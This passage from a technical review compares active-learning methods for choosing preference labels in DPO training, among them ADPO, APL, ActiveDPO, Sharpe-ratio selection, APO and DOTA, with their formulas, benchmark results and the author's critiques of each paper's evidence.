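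About 76 percent of the self-assigned labels matched the dataset's labels, and around 10,400 didn't. The model had given each choice at least a 79 percent chance of being correct, so it was somewhat overconfident, although some of the mismatches may be errors in the dataset. Muldrew and colleagues want annotators to see comparisons like these. But finding them would have meant labeling all 43,904 comparisons, and the average weight is only 0.30 with an error rate of 24 percent and an implicit margin of 2.

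### How many labels ADPO saved

The main experiment trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback comparisons that already had labels, and counted how many of those labels each method used. The responses came from other models, so they weren't on-policy. The results below include the average score on three tests of reasoning and truthfulness (ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag) and on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions out of 10:

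| Method | Labels | Average of three tests | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 59.8 | 6.39 | 4.6% |
| DPO with every label | 62,000 | 62.8 | 7.41 | 13.6% |
| APL | 30,000 | 62.9 | 6.80 | 10.1% |
| ADPO without self-assigned labels | 34,000 | 62.9 | not reported | not reported |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.9 | 7.20 | 12.7% |

ADPO used about a quarter of the labels and beat ordinary DPO on the three tests, but it did slightly worse on both chat benchmarks. On a second model, trained on a smaller dataset, it used 3,652 labels instead of 6,751 and did better than DPO on all of these measures.

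The selection rule doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the researchers dropped the comparisons with large implicit margins instead of letting the model label them, the advantage over DPO on the three tests disappeared. Dropping them also required more than twice as many labels, probably because self-labeling increases the implicit margins and so moves more comparisons past the threshold.

A baseline in the preprint further weakens the claim. ADPO averaged 59.0 on six tests with 32,000 labels, compared with 58.7 for DPO with all 62,000. But DPO had already reached 58.6 after 35,700 labels, without any selection. The remaining labels, nearly half the total, added almost nothing to DPO's average, so ADPO saves few labels compared with stopping DPO early.

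How ADPO compares with DPO also depends on the tests used. In the preprint, ADPO beat fully trained DPO on ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag but lost on the other three tests, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning. With a threshold of 1.0, which reduced the number of labels to 16,000, its mathematics score fell from 27.9 before training to 20.4. The journal version's main results use only the three tests on which ADPO had done better, and TruthfulQA accounts for over three quarters of the improvement in those results.

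### A test on newer models

Oh and colleagues compared APL with random selection on four models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used prompts about harmlessness and helpfulness from Anthropic's data and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The annotators were three reward models of different quality and three sizes of GPT-5. In each setting, the annotator also judged the trained model's responses against the starting model's. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

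Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings. It won all six in which a GPT-5 model was the annotator:

| Prompts and annotator | Model | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
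| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

In two of these settings, APL left the model no better than it was before DPO. Some of APL's largest leads came in settings where the random runs varied widely. For example, when DeBERTa, the weakest reward model, was the annotator and Llama-3.2-3B was the model being trained, APL averaged 96.5 percent on harmlessness, while random selection averaged 73.7 percent with a standard deviation of 38.7 points.

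On an Nvidia H200, APL takes 181 seconds per cycle of generating, selecting and updating, about twenty times the 9 seconds that random selection takes.

### Fewer collapses with Gemma-2B

Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit, in settings where training could ruin the language model even as its win rate rose. For example, Gemma-2B trained on labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety, wrote shorter and shorter responses. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70 percent.

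On the harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and Beaver's labels, and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa's. With APL, it changed by +0.1 points with Beaver's labels and −0.4 points with DeBERTa's. The standard deviation for random selection with Beaver's labels was 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run out of three would produce.

The benefit doesn't hold across datasets. Average accuracy fell by more than 5 points in four of the harmlessness settings with random selection and in none with APL. On UltraFeedback, it fell by that much in three settings with each method, and in one UltraFeedback setting the model collapsed with APL but improved slightly with random selection. With three runs per setting, a few unlucky seeds could account for much of this. According to the paper's abstract, APL fails to mitigate collapse, but according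 to its analysis, APL helps most clearly in settings prone to collapse.

### Why random selection did so well

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pretraining that preference training mainly adjusts their style. If so, almost any pair of on-policy responses is useful for training, and random selection adds variety without extra work. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because it includes no weakly pretrained model and no responses from other sources.

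If newer models make fewer confident mistakes, ranking by implicit margin mostly selects comparisons on which the annotator agrees with the model. DPO gives those labels little weight, so the model changes less, which could also explain both the lower win rates with GPT-5 and the fewer collapses on harmlessness. Counting how often the annotator contradicted the model on the selected comparisons, as Muldrew and colleagues did, would help check this.

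The number of labels may also matter. Oh and colleagues trained on about 10,000 comparisons per run, according to their listed settings. The lead that Muldrew and colleagues found on film reviews was already shrinking at 768 comparisons, so any early lead in Oh and colleagues' runs could have disappeared long before the final evaluation.

Oh and colleagues list as limitations that they tested only one selection method, on models of at most 7 billion parameters and a narrow range of datasets. Their version of APL combines the entropy filter with the implicit margin, so they didn't test the simpler rule that Muldrew and colleagues recommend. Their results are strong evidence against using this version by default, but the results don't rule out methods based on diversity or on a better estimate of which labels will contradict the model.

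### Predicting the annotator's answer

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, try to estimate whether a label will contradict the model. Suppose the model gives response A a probability $q$ of winning, while the annotator picks A with probability $p$. When the annotator picks A, the DPO update favors A with a strength of $1-q$. When the annotator picks B, it favors B with a strength of $q$. On average the movement toward A is

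$$p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q.$$

The expected change therefore depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the annotator's actual tendency. Four cases show how this differs from the two rules based on the implicit margin:

| Case | $q$ | $p$ | Largest implicit margin first | ADPO with $\gamma = 1.3$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.9 | 0.9 | Ranks high | Model labels it | 0 |
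| Confident and wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 | Ranks high | Model labels it, usually wrongly | 0.7 |
| True tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ranks last | Annotator labels it | 0 |
| Clear to people, unknown to the model | 0.5 | 0.9 | Ranks last | Annotator labels it | 0.4 |

Only the gap prioritizes both cases in which the model has something to learn. Because $p$ is unknown before labeling, Vu and colleagues estimate it with a separate preference model for each quality they want to improve, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They train these models on the labels collected so far, starting with a random first round. The method multiplies the gap by a gradient-based measure of how new the comparison is, and trains on 300 labels in each of six rounds.

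With Qwen3.5-9B and a dataset covering helpfulness and harmlessness, the method's average reward was 10.7, compared with 9.4 for random selection. On datasets with four or five qualities, its lead over random selection was only 0.1 to 0.7 points on scores of about 70 to 80. Two older active methods, neither of them APL, did worse than random selection on the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with all three models tested. The experiments don't test the gap separately from the measure of newness, so they don't show how much predicting the annotator's answer contributed. If the preference model and the language model make the same mistake on a comparison, the estimated gap will be small and the method will miss that comparison.

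## Using gradients to choose comparisons for DPO

The implicit margin of a comparison shows which response the model predicts will be preferred, but not which weights a label would change or whether earlier labels have already determined those weights. The gradient of the implicit margin provides this information. Its entry for each weight is the rate at which the margin changes as that weight changes.

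### From the margin to its gradient

For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the gradient of the implicit margin is

$$g = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

The reference model does not appear in $g$ because its weights never change. Let $p$ be the model's probability that $y_1$ wins, and let $c$ be 1 if the annotator picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. A DPO step on the label then moves the weights in the direction $(c-p)\,g$. The update for a linear reward has the same form, with the feature difference $z$ in place of $g$. The information in one comparison is therefore $p(1-p)\,gg^\top$, and the information matrix and the uncertainty norm also carry over with $g$ replacing $z$.

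Suppose a model has only two weights, both currently 0.5. The first controls how formally it writes and the second how briefly. The responses in pair A differ only in formality, giving the gradient $(2, 0)$, while those in pair B differ only in length, giving $(0, 2)$. Both pairs have an implicit margin of 1. Earlier labels have supplied 16 units of information about the first weight and 1 unit about the second.

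| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin | 1 | 1 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Uncertainty norm | 0.5 | 2 |
| Determinant after labeling (16 before) | 16.8 | 28.6 |

Both pairs have an implicit margin of 1, so a rule that favors large or small margins can't choose between them. But the prediction for A is fairly certain, with a margin of $1 \pm 0.5$, while the prediction for B could easily be wrong, with a margin of $1 \pm 2$. Labeling A also wouldn't change the second weight, so the prediction for B would stay the same.

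### D-optimal design at the last layer

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, simplify the gradient by assuming that the model is log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big).$$

The features $\phi$ come from the language model's last hidden layer and stay fixed, so $\theta$ is a single layer of weights on top of them. The implicit margin is then

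$$m = \beta\,(\theta^\top z - b), \qquad b = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

where $z$ is again the difference between the two responses' features. The term $b$ shifts the margin but doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is simply $\beta z$. Kveton and colleagues can therefore apply D-optimal design almost as for a reward model. Their online version works as follows:

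1. Fit $\theta$ to the labels collected so far.
2. Score each unlabeled comparison by $\beta^2 p(1-p)\, z^\top H^{-1} z$, where $H$ is the information matrix.
3. Send the comparison with the highest score to the annotator.
4. Add its information to $H$ and return to step 1.
5. When the label budget runs out, train the language model with DPO on the chosen comparisons.

They call this version ADPO, but it is unrelated to the threshold method of the same name. To reduce computation in their experiments, they refit $\theta$ only when the number of labels doubles and score 256 random candidates at each step. To guard against early overconfidence, they also subtract three standard errors from the size of each predicted margin, with a minimum of 0. For example, a margin of 4 with a standard error of 1 counts as 1. This raises $p(1-p)$ from 0.018 to 0.197, so a comparison the model may be confidently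 wrong about is more likely to be selected. The trends at larger label counts were much the same without this adjustment.

The practical version of Das and colleagues' method also uses the uncertainty norm but leaves out $p(1-p)$ and $\beta$, so it selects varied comparisons without accounting for whether their outcomes are predictable.

An offline version, ADPO+, filters comparisons that already have labels. It first fits $\theta$ to all of them and then picks a subset using the same score.

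Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in any implicit margin in the pool shrinks in proportion to $d/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. The proof allows only one label per comparison, which is realistic, but it also assumes the pool is varied enough that the best remaining comparison is always nearly as informative as those already used. They don't bound how far a real pool falls short of this. In their language-model tests, $d$ is 4,096 and $n$ is at most 4,096, so $d/\sqrt{n}$ is at least 64. Their assumptions already limit the error to about 2 before multiplying by $\beta$, so the result describes how fast the error shrinks but probably guarantees little at that scale.

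### How the last-layer method performed

The first tests used image data that matched the theory. Kveton and colleagues took 384 features per image from a standard vision network, treated one class of image as preferred to the rest, and simulated labels for 65,536 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the offline version needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to get its largest margin error as low as random selection did with 32,768. The offline version had access to all 65,536 labels before choosing, so this fourfold reduction is in training data, not annotation. The online version, which could reduce annotation, came second on this measure. At larger label counts, it beat random selection and both older active methods on all three measures.

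The results with language models were weaker. Kveton and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a public preference dataset, each with two existing responses, and trained Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3 on 2,048 to 4,096 of the comparisons. The baselines were random selection, the method of Das and colleagues, and the largest-implicit-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues. The offline version clearly had the best average margins and the lowest loss. At the larger label counts, the online version was among the best three of the five methods. The ranking of methods was least clear on accuracy at identifying the preferred response, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to the many pairs in which the two responses were similar in quality.

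Selection had little room to improve results in this test because, at 4,096 labels, any two methods must share at least 3,192 comparisons, or 78 percent of their training data. According to the paper's formulas, the scores also cover the whole pool, including the comparisons used for training. Kveton and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used for these tests, and they didn't have a judge compare the trained models' own responses. The experiments therefore support the offline version as a way to fit a pool of existing labels, but provide little evidence of how much human annotation the online version would save.

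### Gradients from inside the language model

In the earlier example, where the reward is $uv$ times friendliness, the last-layer formula did not count the value of a label that would change $v$. A gradient over both layers counts that value because its entry for $v$ is $u$ times friendliness.

Xiaoqiang Lin and colleagues, who presented *ActiveDPO* at the ICLR conference in 2026, accordingly use gradients from throughout the language model. Each round, the current model writes new responses, and the method picks comparisons one at a time by the score

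$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward and $V$ sums the outer products of the gradient differences already selected. This is the uncertainty norm with gradients as features, and the method adds each choice to $V$ immediately, as greedy D-optimal design does. After the batch has labels, DPO updates the model, and the next round recomputes the gradients, including those of comparisons from earlier rounds.

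Lin and colleagues argue that this anticipates the effect of a label better than the implicit margin does, because a gradient captures the direction and size of the change the label would cause. This is only partly true, because the size of a DPO update also depends on how surprising the label is, and their score leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. Their score ranks a pair with an uncertainty norm of 2 and an implicit margin of 4 above one with a norm of 1 and a margin of 0. D-optimal design would score the first pair 0.07 and the second 0.25, because the annotator will probably confirm the model's prediction on the first.

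### Compressing the gradients

A full gradient is as large as the model, so one from Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion entries. ActiveDPO compresses it in two steps:

1. It attaches a LoRA adapter and computes gradients only for the adapter's weights, which number 1 to 2 percent of the model's.
2. It multiplies each of these gradients by a random matrix, which reduces it to 8,192 numbers.

The second step works because of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that a random projection approximately preserves inner products between vectors. Projecting two gradients of length 1 to 8,192 dimensions typically changes their inner product by about 0.01. The uncertainty norm can be computed from the projected gradients because, once $V$ includes a small constant term, the norm depends on the original gradients only through their inner products.

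For a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA gradients for 3,000 responses would take up at least 840 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, but only about 0.1 gigabytes after projection. Lin and colleagues found that projecting to fewer than 8,192 dimensions made the trained model worse, and that using more did not improve it.

They also rescale every gradient to length 1, so that response length doesn't affect the score. The paper justifies this in one place by stating that longer texts have smaller gradients, and in another by stating the opposite about longer responses. Both can happen, because averaging over tokens tends to shrink the gradient of a long text, while summing over them, as DPO's implicit reward does, tends to enlarge it. Rescaling improved results with Gemma-2B on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. It made only a marginal difference on Reddit summaries, whose lengths vary less.

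Rescaling also changes what the rule selects. If the method rescales each response's gradient separately, as the description suggests, the difference between two gradients is 0 when they point the same way and longest when they point in opposite directions. The rule then favors pairs of responses that would change the model in very different ways. With 50 labels per round, ten rounds cover at most 500 of the 8,192 dimensions, so for much of a short run the score may measure novelty more than it estimates what the annotator could correct.

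### ActiveDPO against random selection

Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and WebGPT questions. In each round they drew 1,000 prompts and had the model write three responses to each, which gave 3,000 possible comparisons. Each method chose 50 of these, and DPO then made four passes over the labeled data. Reward models trained on human choices supplied the labels and scored the final models on 100 prompts per task.

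ActiveDPO generally produced higher average rewards than random selection, the method of Das and colleagues, and that of Muldrew and colleagues. In the last few rounds, it also usually had the highest win rate against the initial model. The paper plots these results but doesn't state an average gain over random selection or the number of random seeds. In one setting, the methods performed about equally by the end. Lin and colleagues say that selection tends to matter less for larger models and very noisy datasets.

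ActiveDPO's lead is harder to interpret for two reasons. ActiveDPO received new responses from the improving model, while the method of Das and colleagues kept its original ones, so the comparison between the two doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. The reward models also belonged to the DeBERTa family, as did the weakest annotator in the tests by Oh and colleagues, so an independent judge would have been a better check.

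Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well with Gemma-2B. With Llama-2-7B, it started well on both tasks but then fell behind random selection. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model making fewer confident mistakes as training goes on.

They also tested whether different models need different data. They split a fine-tuning dataset into two groups of similar texts and trained one copy of Gemma-2B on each, then trained both copies with DPO on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for the second copy but the worst for the first. This supports using gradients from the model being trained rather than features from an unrelated network, although it doesn't show that gradients would have predicted which dataset suited which copy.

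### The Sharpe ratio of an unknown label

Before annotation, there are two possible DPO updates, one for each answer. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, score a comparison by considering both. They borrow the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides an investment's expected return by the variability of that return. Here the return is the length of the gradient:

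$$SR = \frac{p_1\|G_1\| + p_2\|G_2\|}{\text{standard deviation of } \|G\|}.$$

$G_1$ is the gradient of the DPO loss if the annotator picks the first response, and $G_2$ is the gradient if the annotator picks the second. The probabilities of these two choices are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The first version of the method, SHARP, sets both probabilities to one half. The second, W-SHARP, computes them from the implicit reward.

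Belakaria and colleagues divide by the standard deviation to penalize comparisons whose gradient depends heavily on which response the annotator prefers. They give the example of a sensible response paired with gibberish. The annotator is unlikely to prefer the gibberish, but if they did, the gradient would be very large, and this possibility would inflate an average that gave both outcomes equal weight.

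The two gradients point in opposite directions and have lengths $\sigma(-m)\|g\|$ and $\sigma(m)\|g\|$, where $m$ is the implicit margin. At a margin of 2, these are 0.12 and 0.88 times $\|g\|$. If both answers are equally likely, the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.38, both times $\|g\|$, so the ratio is 1.31. The length of $g$ cancels. In general, the scores simplify to

$$\text{SHARP} = \frac{1}{\tanh(|m|/2)}, \qquad \text{W-SHARP} = \frac{1}{\sinh(|m|/2)}.$$

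| Absolute implicit margin | SHARP | W-SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.08 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.28 |

Belakaria and colleagues present the cancellation as a computational advantage, because the method no longer has to compute two gradients for every candidate. But it also removes the gradient's length from the score. Pairs A and B in the example at the start of this section therefore get the same score, 2.16 under SHARP. Both versions select the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, so they rank pairs of nearly identical responses, which hardly affect the model, above more informative pairs. A score that subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation instead of dividing by it would still depend on the gradient's length.

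The SHARP and W-SHARP formulas also rank every set of candidates in the same order, apart from ties. Belakaria and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly and concluded that a prior estimate of the annotator's answer may be unnecessary. A simpler explanation for the similar performance is that the methods choose the same comparisons when given the same model and candidates.

They tested both on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit comments. At each step, the rule chose 64 of 384 candidates, all with existing responses and labels, and DPO made one update. The runs ended after 28,672 labels. GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with the datasets' preferred ones, judging each pair in both orders.

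Both versions beat ordinary DPO trained on randomly drawn comparisons in all six settings, by up to 5 percent in win rate. The experiments measured win rate after every 4,096 labels, but the paper doesn't report the average gain or the number of random seeds, and it doesn't compare against any other active method. The results support selecting comparisons with small implicit margins on these datasets, which conflicts with Muldrew and colleagues' rule of selecting large ones. Their experiments used at most 768 labels and took responses from the model being trained, and either difference could explain why the opposite rule worked there.

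### The price of a gradient

Muldrew and colleagues' rule and the Sharpe ratio need only forward passes, in which the model computes the probabilities of existing text. ActiveDPO also needs a backward pass to compute each response's gradient, so scoring typically takes two to three times as much compute. In its experiments, ActiveDPO scored 60 comparisons for each one labeled. Kveton and colleagues' method needs less compute because it can take last-layer features from one forward pass and reuse them throughout.

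For $n$ candidates, $k$ LoRA weights and $d$ projected dimensions, Lin and colleagues give the computational complexity of selection as $O(nkd + nd^2 + d^3)$. The first term covers the random projection, and the others cover scoring and inverting $V$. They note that in practice the forward and backward passes take most of the time, since graphics processors are fast at matrix multiplication. They answer the objection that selection is expensive by arguing that human annotation usually costs far more than computing. This argument is less convincing when an AI judge supplies the labels, and the paper doesn't report running times that would help compare the expense of selection with that of labelling.

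A developer could also use the extra computing for a separate reward model, since Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that their own attempts without one weren't competitive. They didn't test selection by gradients, so better comparisons might narrow that gap. However, all three gradient papers measure their gains within DPO, and none compares its best result with online RLHF.

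### When the model moves

A gradient describes a model accurately only close to its current weights. Suppose the implicit margin of a pair is $uv$, where the weights $u$ and $v are currently 1 and 0. If both weights rise by 0.1, the gradient predicts that the margin will rise by 0.10, and it actually rises by 0.11. If both rise by 2, the predicted increase is 2 and the actual increase is 6. Training on a batch of labels could therefore make a comparison much more or less informative than its score suggested.

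Lin and colleagues base their theoretical defense on work on very wide neural networks, whose gradients barely change during training. They prove that the error in an implicit margin is at most a multiple of the uncertainty norm plus a remainder. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the remainder shrinks only as the network's width to the power $-1/6$, so halving it takes a network about 64 times as wide. The proof covers only fully connected networks and assumes a penalty in the DPO loss that the experiments leave out.

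Extending the proof to transformers, the architecture of the language models Lin and colleagues train, would need two results. There is already a proof that inner products between gradients stay nearly constant in very wide transformers. There is no general proof that the trained network's predictions then follow the matching statistical model, which Lin and colleagues call the main theoretical gap. They point to other researchers' experiments that support this second result and to their own results, which show that the rule can be useful but don't test whether the gradients stayed constant. Comparing each pair's gradient before and after a round of DPO would test that directly.

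Recomputing the gradients after every 50 labels gives some practical protection against outdated scores, because each lasts for only one batch. Kveton and colleagues have less protection because their online version updates $\theta$ as labels arrive but trains the language model only at the end, so its features never reflect how DPO changes the earlier layers. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only log-linear models and offer their experiments with Llama and Phi-3 as evidence that the method works for other models, but the online version had no clear lead in those experiments.

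## Choosing prompts and ordering them

Gradient methods rank comparisons between existing responses, so someone must already have chosen the prompts. A developer who doesn't want to generate responses for a whole pool of prompts has to judge each prompt before seeing any responses to it.

The choice of prompts also determines which skills and users the data covers. Picking a better pair of responses to a tax question doesn't change how many tax questions the data contains. Suppose 10 percent of the prompts in a pool are mathematics, and a rule selects 80 percent of the mathematics prompts and 20 percent of the others. Mathematics then makes up 31 percent of the selected data, and the model may improve at mathematics but not at what most users ask about.

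### Four ways to score a prompt

One way to score a prompt is by output entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different responses. Muldrew and colleagues used it to filter prompts. A second score is reward uncertainty, which is how uncertain a reward model's predictions are for the responses. A third is the spread of predicted rewards among several sampled responses. A fourth is difficulty, which is how badly the current model does on the prompt, measured for example by its share of wrong answers or its DPO loss.

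These invented examples show how the scores can disagree:

| Prompt | Output entropy | Reward uncertainty | Spread of rewards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| A poem about autumn, which the model writes well in many ways | High | Low | Low | Low |
| An algebra problem the model solves half the time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A question in an unlabeled field, always answered with the same mistake | Low | High | Low | High |

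Ranking by entropy puts the poem prompt first, although a preference label between two good poems may teach the model little. Difficulty ranks the last prompt first, but comparing two responses that make the same mistake can't correct it, so another model or a person would have to supply a better response.

For prompts with checkable answers, the spread of rewards depends only on the probability $p$ that the model is right. Two sampled answers differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50 percent at $p = 0.5$, 18 percent at 0.9 and 2 percent at 0.99.

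Some evidence for this kind of score comes from training on correct answers instead of preferences. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) studies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. A filter chose 8 of every 24 prompts by their estimated chance of success, before the model generated any answers. With the same number of generated tokens, the filter improved two of six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points, and made no significant difference to the other four.

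### The prompt with the most uncertain pair

Active Preference Optimization (APO), the method of Das and colleagues, scores a prompt by its most uncertain pair of responses. It selects

$$x_t = \arg\max_x \max_{y_1,y_2} \|\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\|_{H^{-1}},$$

which is the prompt where some pair has the largest uncertainty norm. An annotator labels that pair, and the method refits the reward weights and updates $H$ before choosing again. At the end, it averages all the weight estimates it has made and picks the response with the highest reward under that average.

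Their example of how random selection can fail has $N$ prompts with two responses each, and each response has two features. On all but one prompt, the better response's features minus the other's are $(1, 0)$. On the remaining prompt, the difference is $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, so the true margin is $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

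Das and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $2\log(N-1)$. With 10,000 prompts, the true margin is 9.2 and annotators pick the better response 99.99 percent of the time. If a developer labels 100 random prompts, there is a 98 percent chance that the sample misses the exception and every label is correct. Those labels involve only the first feature, so the fitted weights are $(\alpha, 0)$. The predicted margin on the exceptional prompt is then $-\alpha/2$, so the model confidently ranks the wrong response higher.

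APO would select the exceptional prompt first or second, because after one label on an ordinary prompt, the exceptional one is the most uncertain. If both labels are correct, the fitted weights equal the true ones.

The gap from random selection lasts as long as there are far fewer labels than prompts. But it affects only one prompt in 10,000, where the model loses 9.2 units of reward, or about 0.0009 averaged over the pool. The 9.2-unit loss might worry a developer who cares about a rare but dangerous request, while one who cares about typical users could ignore it.

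### What the theorem guarantees

Das and colleagues also prove that APO's error shrinks as labels accumulate. With high probability, the chosen response on the worst prompt falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$S^{3/2}\, d\, \sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}},$$

ignoring logarithms. $T$ is the number of labels, $d$ the number of features and $S$ a limit on the size of the weights. Four times as many labels halve the bound. The factor $\kappa$ is $1/(p(1-p))$ for the most predictable comparison that the assumptions allow. It is about 10 if margins reach 2 and about 400 if they reach 6.

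The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of limited size. It also assumes that the method can request a label for any prompt and response pair. In the constructed pool, $\kappa$ is about 100 million, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at 100 labels, even though two labels are nearly always enough. The formula is much more useful for understanding how fast the error shrinks than for estimating how many labels a project needs.

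A second version of APO doesn't need a linear reward. It keeps a list of candidate responses for each prompt, removes those that others clearly beat, and stops collecting preferences for a prompt once only one response remains.

### APO in practice

Das and colleagues tested APO with GPT-2 on film reviews, using a pool of 5,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on 5 percent of the pool, selected by APO, predicted preferences more accurately than one trained on a random 40 percent. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning, using 10 percent of the pool selected by APO or 40 percent selected at random. The APO model won 60 percent of the comparisons between the two. A sentiment classifier supplied both the labels and the final scores.

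They also tested Gemma-2B on Anthropic's dialogues, where APO again won 60 percent of comparisons after 2,000 labels for each method. They built the pool to include many close pairs. About 56 percent of its pairs had a margin between −1 and 1 under the reward model that served as the true reward, compared with 43 percent of the original pairs. Random selection therefore used more of its labels on close pairs than it would have on the original data.

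In both experiments, every prompt came with a fixed pair of responses, so choosing a prompt also meant choosing its pair. The results therefore don't show how much choosing prompts contributed by itself.

### Choosing the prompt and one response

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose the prompt for which they are least sure how good the best response is. Its score is

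$$\max_y \overline{f}(x,y) - \max_y \underline{f}(x,y),$$

where $\overline f$ and $\underline f$ are upper and lower bounds on a response's Borda value, the probability that it beats a randomly drawn response to the same prompt. The method then takes the response with the highest upper bound and has an annotator compare it with a random one. Each label is thus a direct observation of whether that response beats a random opponent.

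The earlier example with responses A to D shows how Mehta and colleagues' rule differs from APO, using rewards in place of Borda values for simplicity. The highest upper bound is 2.2 and the highest lower bound is 1.8, so the prompt scores only 0.4. C and D are very uncertain, but A is already known to be good. A second prompt with two responses, each with a reward of 0.75 ± 0.75, would score 1.5, so the rule would select it instead. APO would probably prefer the first prompt, because the margin between C and D has a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with 1.1 for the second prompt's pair.

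Mehta and colleagues prove that the error on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, provided that the rewards and the Borda values are smooth in the same mathematical sense. Das and colleagues object that this assumption generally fails under the Bradley-Terry model when rewards are linear, because the Borda values are not linear in the same features. They also argue that a random opponent wastes labels because it loses nearly every time. Mehta and colleagues reduce this problem in their language-model version by drawing the opponent from the reference model, so that the opponent is at least fluent text.

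They tested the effect of prompt choice alone in a simulation with ten random reward functions, where one number represented the prompt and another the response. Their full method had lower error at both the median and the worst prompt than a version that chose responses the same way but drew prompts at random. This is cleaner evidence for choosing prompts than APO's experiments provide, although real prompts are far more complicated.

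A later revision tests GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator. The method beat DPO with random selection fairly consistently, especially later in training. Mehta and colleagues describe the results as noisy and say they lacked the resources to run many seeds. One dataset used quiz questions to teach models to leave an answer blank when unsure. On this dataset, which they tested only with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, active selection made the models abstain more often on questions they would have got wrong, but the models rarely abstained with either method.

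### Selecting before generating

Both methods need responses before they can score a prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, try to avoid most of that generation. Their system, DOTA, works on groups of similar questions:

1. Generate and label pairs for a random 3 percent of the questions.
2. Use them to train an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to place each question close to its own labeled pair.
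3. Divide the whole pool into groups with these embeddings.
4. Sample questions from a promising group, generate responses, and have a reward model pick the better one.
5. Update that group's score, and repeat until 30 percent of the pool has responses.
6. Train with online DPO, then start another round of selection.

A group's score is its average preference perplexity plus a bonus for groups that the system has rarely sampled. For one comparison, preference perplexity is

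$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

which is high when the model finds the rejected response more probable than the chosen one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues justify this as an approximation of the size of the DPO gradient, but the value of a log-ratio doesn't determine its gradient. For example, in a model whose only weight is the log-odds between two responses, the gradient of the log-odds is 1 whether the weight is 0 or 5. The score also depends on length. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100 give a score of 100 from the difference in length alone. DOTA may therefore favor questions on which the reward model scores longer answers higher.

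The results are nevertheless better than with random questions. Computation is in units of $10^{18}$ operations, and the scores are averages over objective benchmarks and open-ended tasks:

| Model | Questions used per round | Computation | Objective benchmarks | Open-ended tasks |
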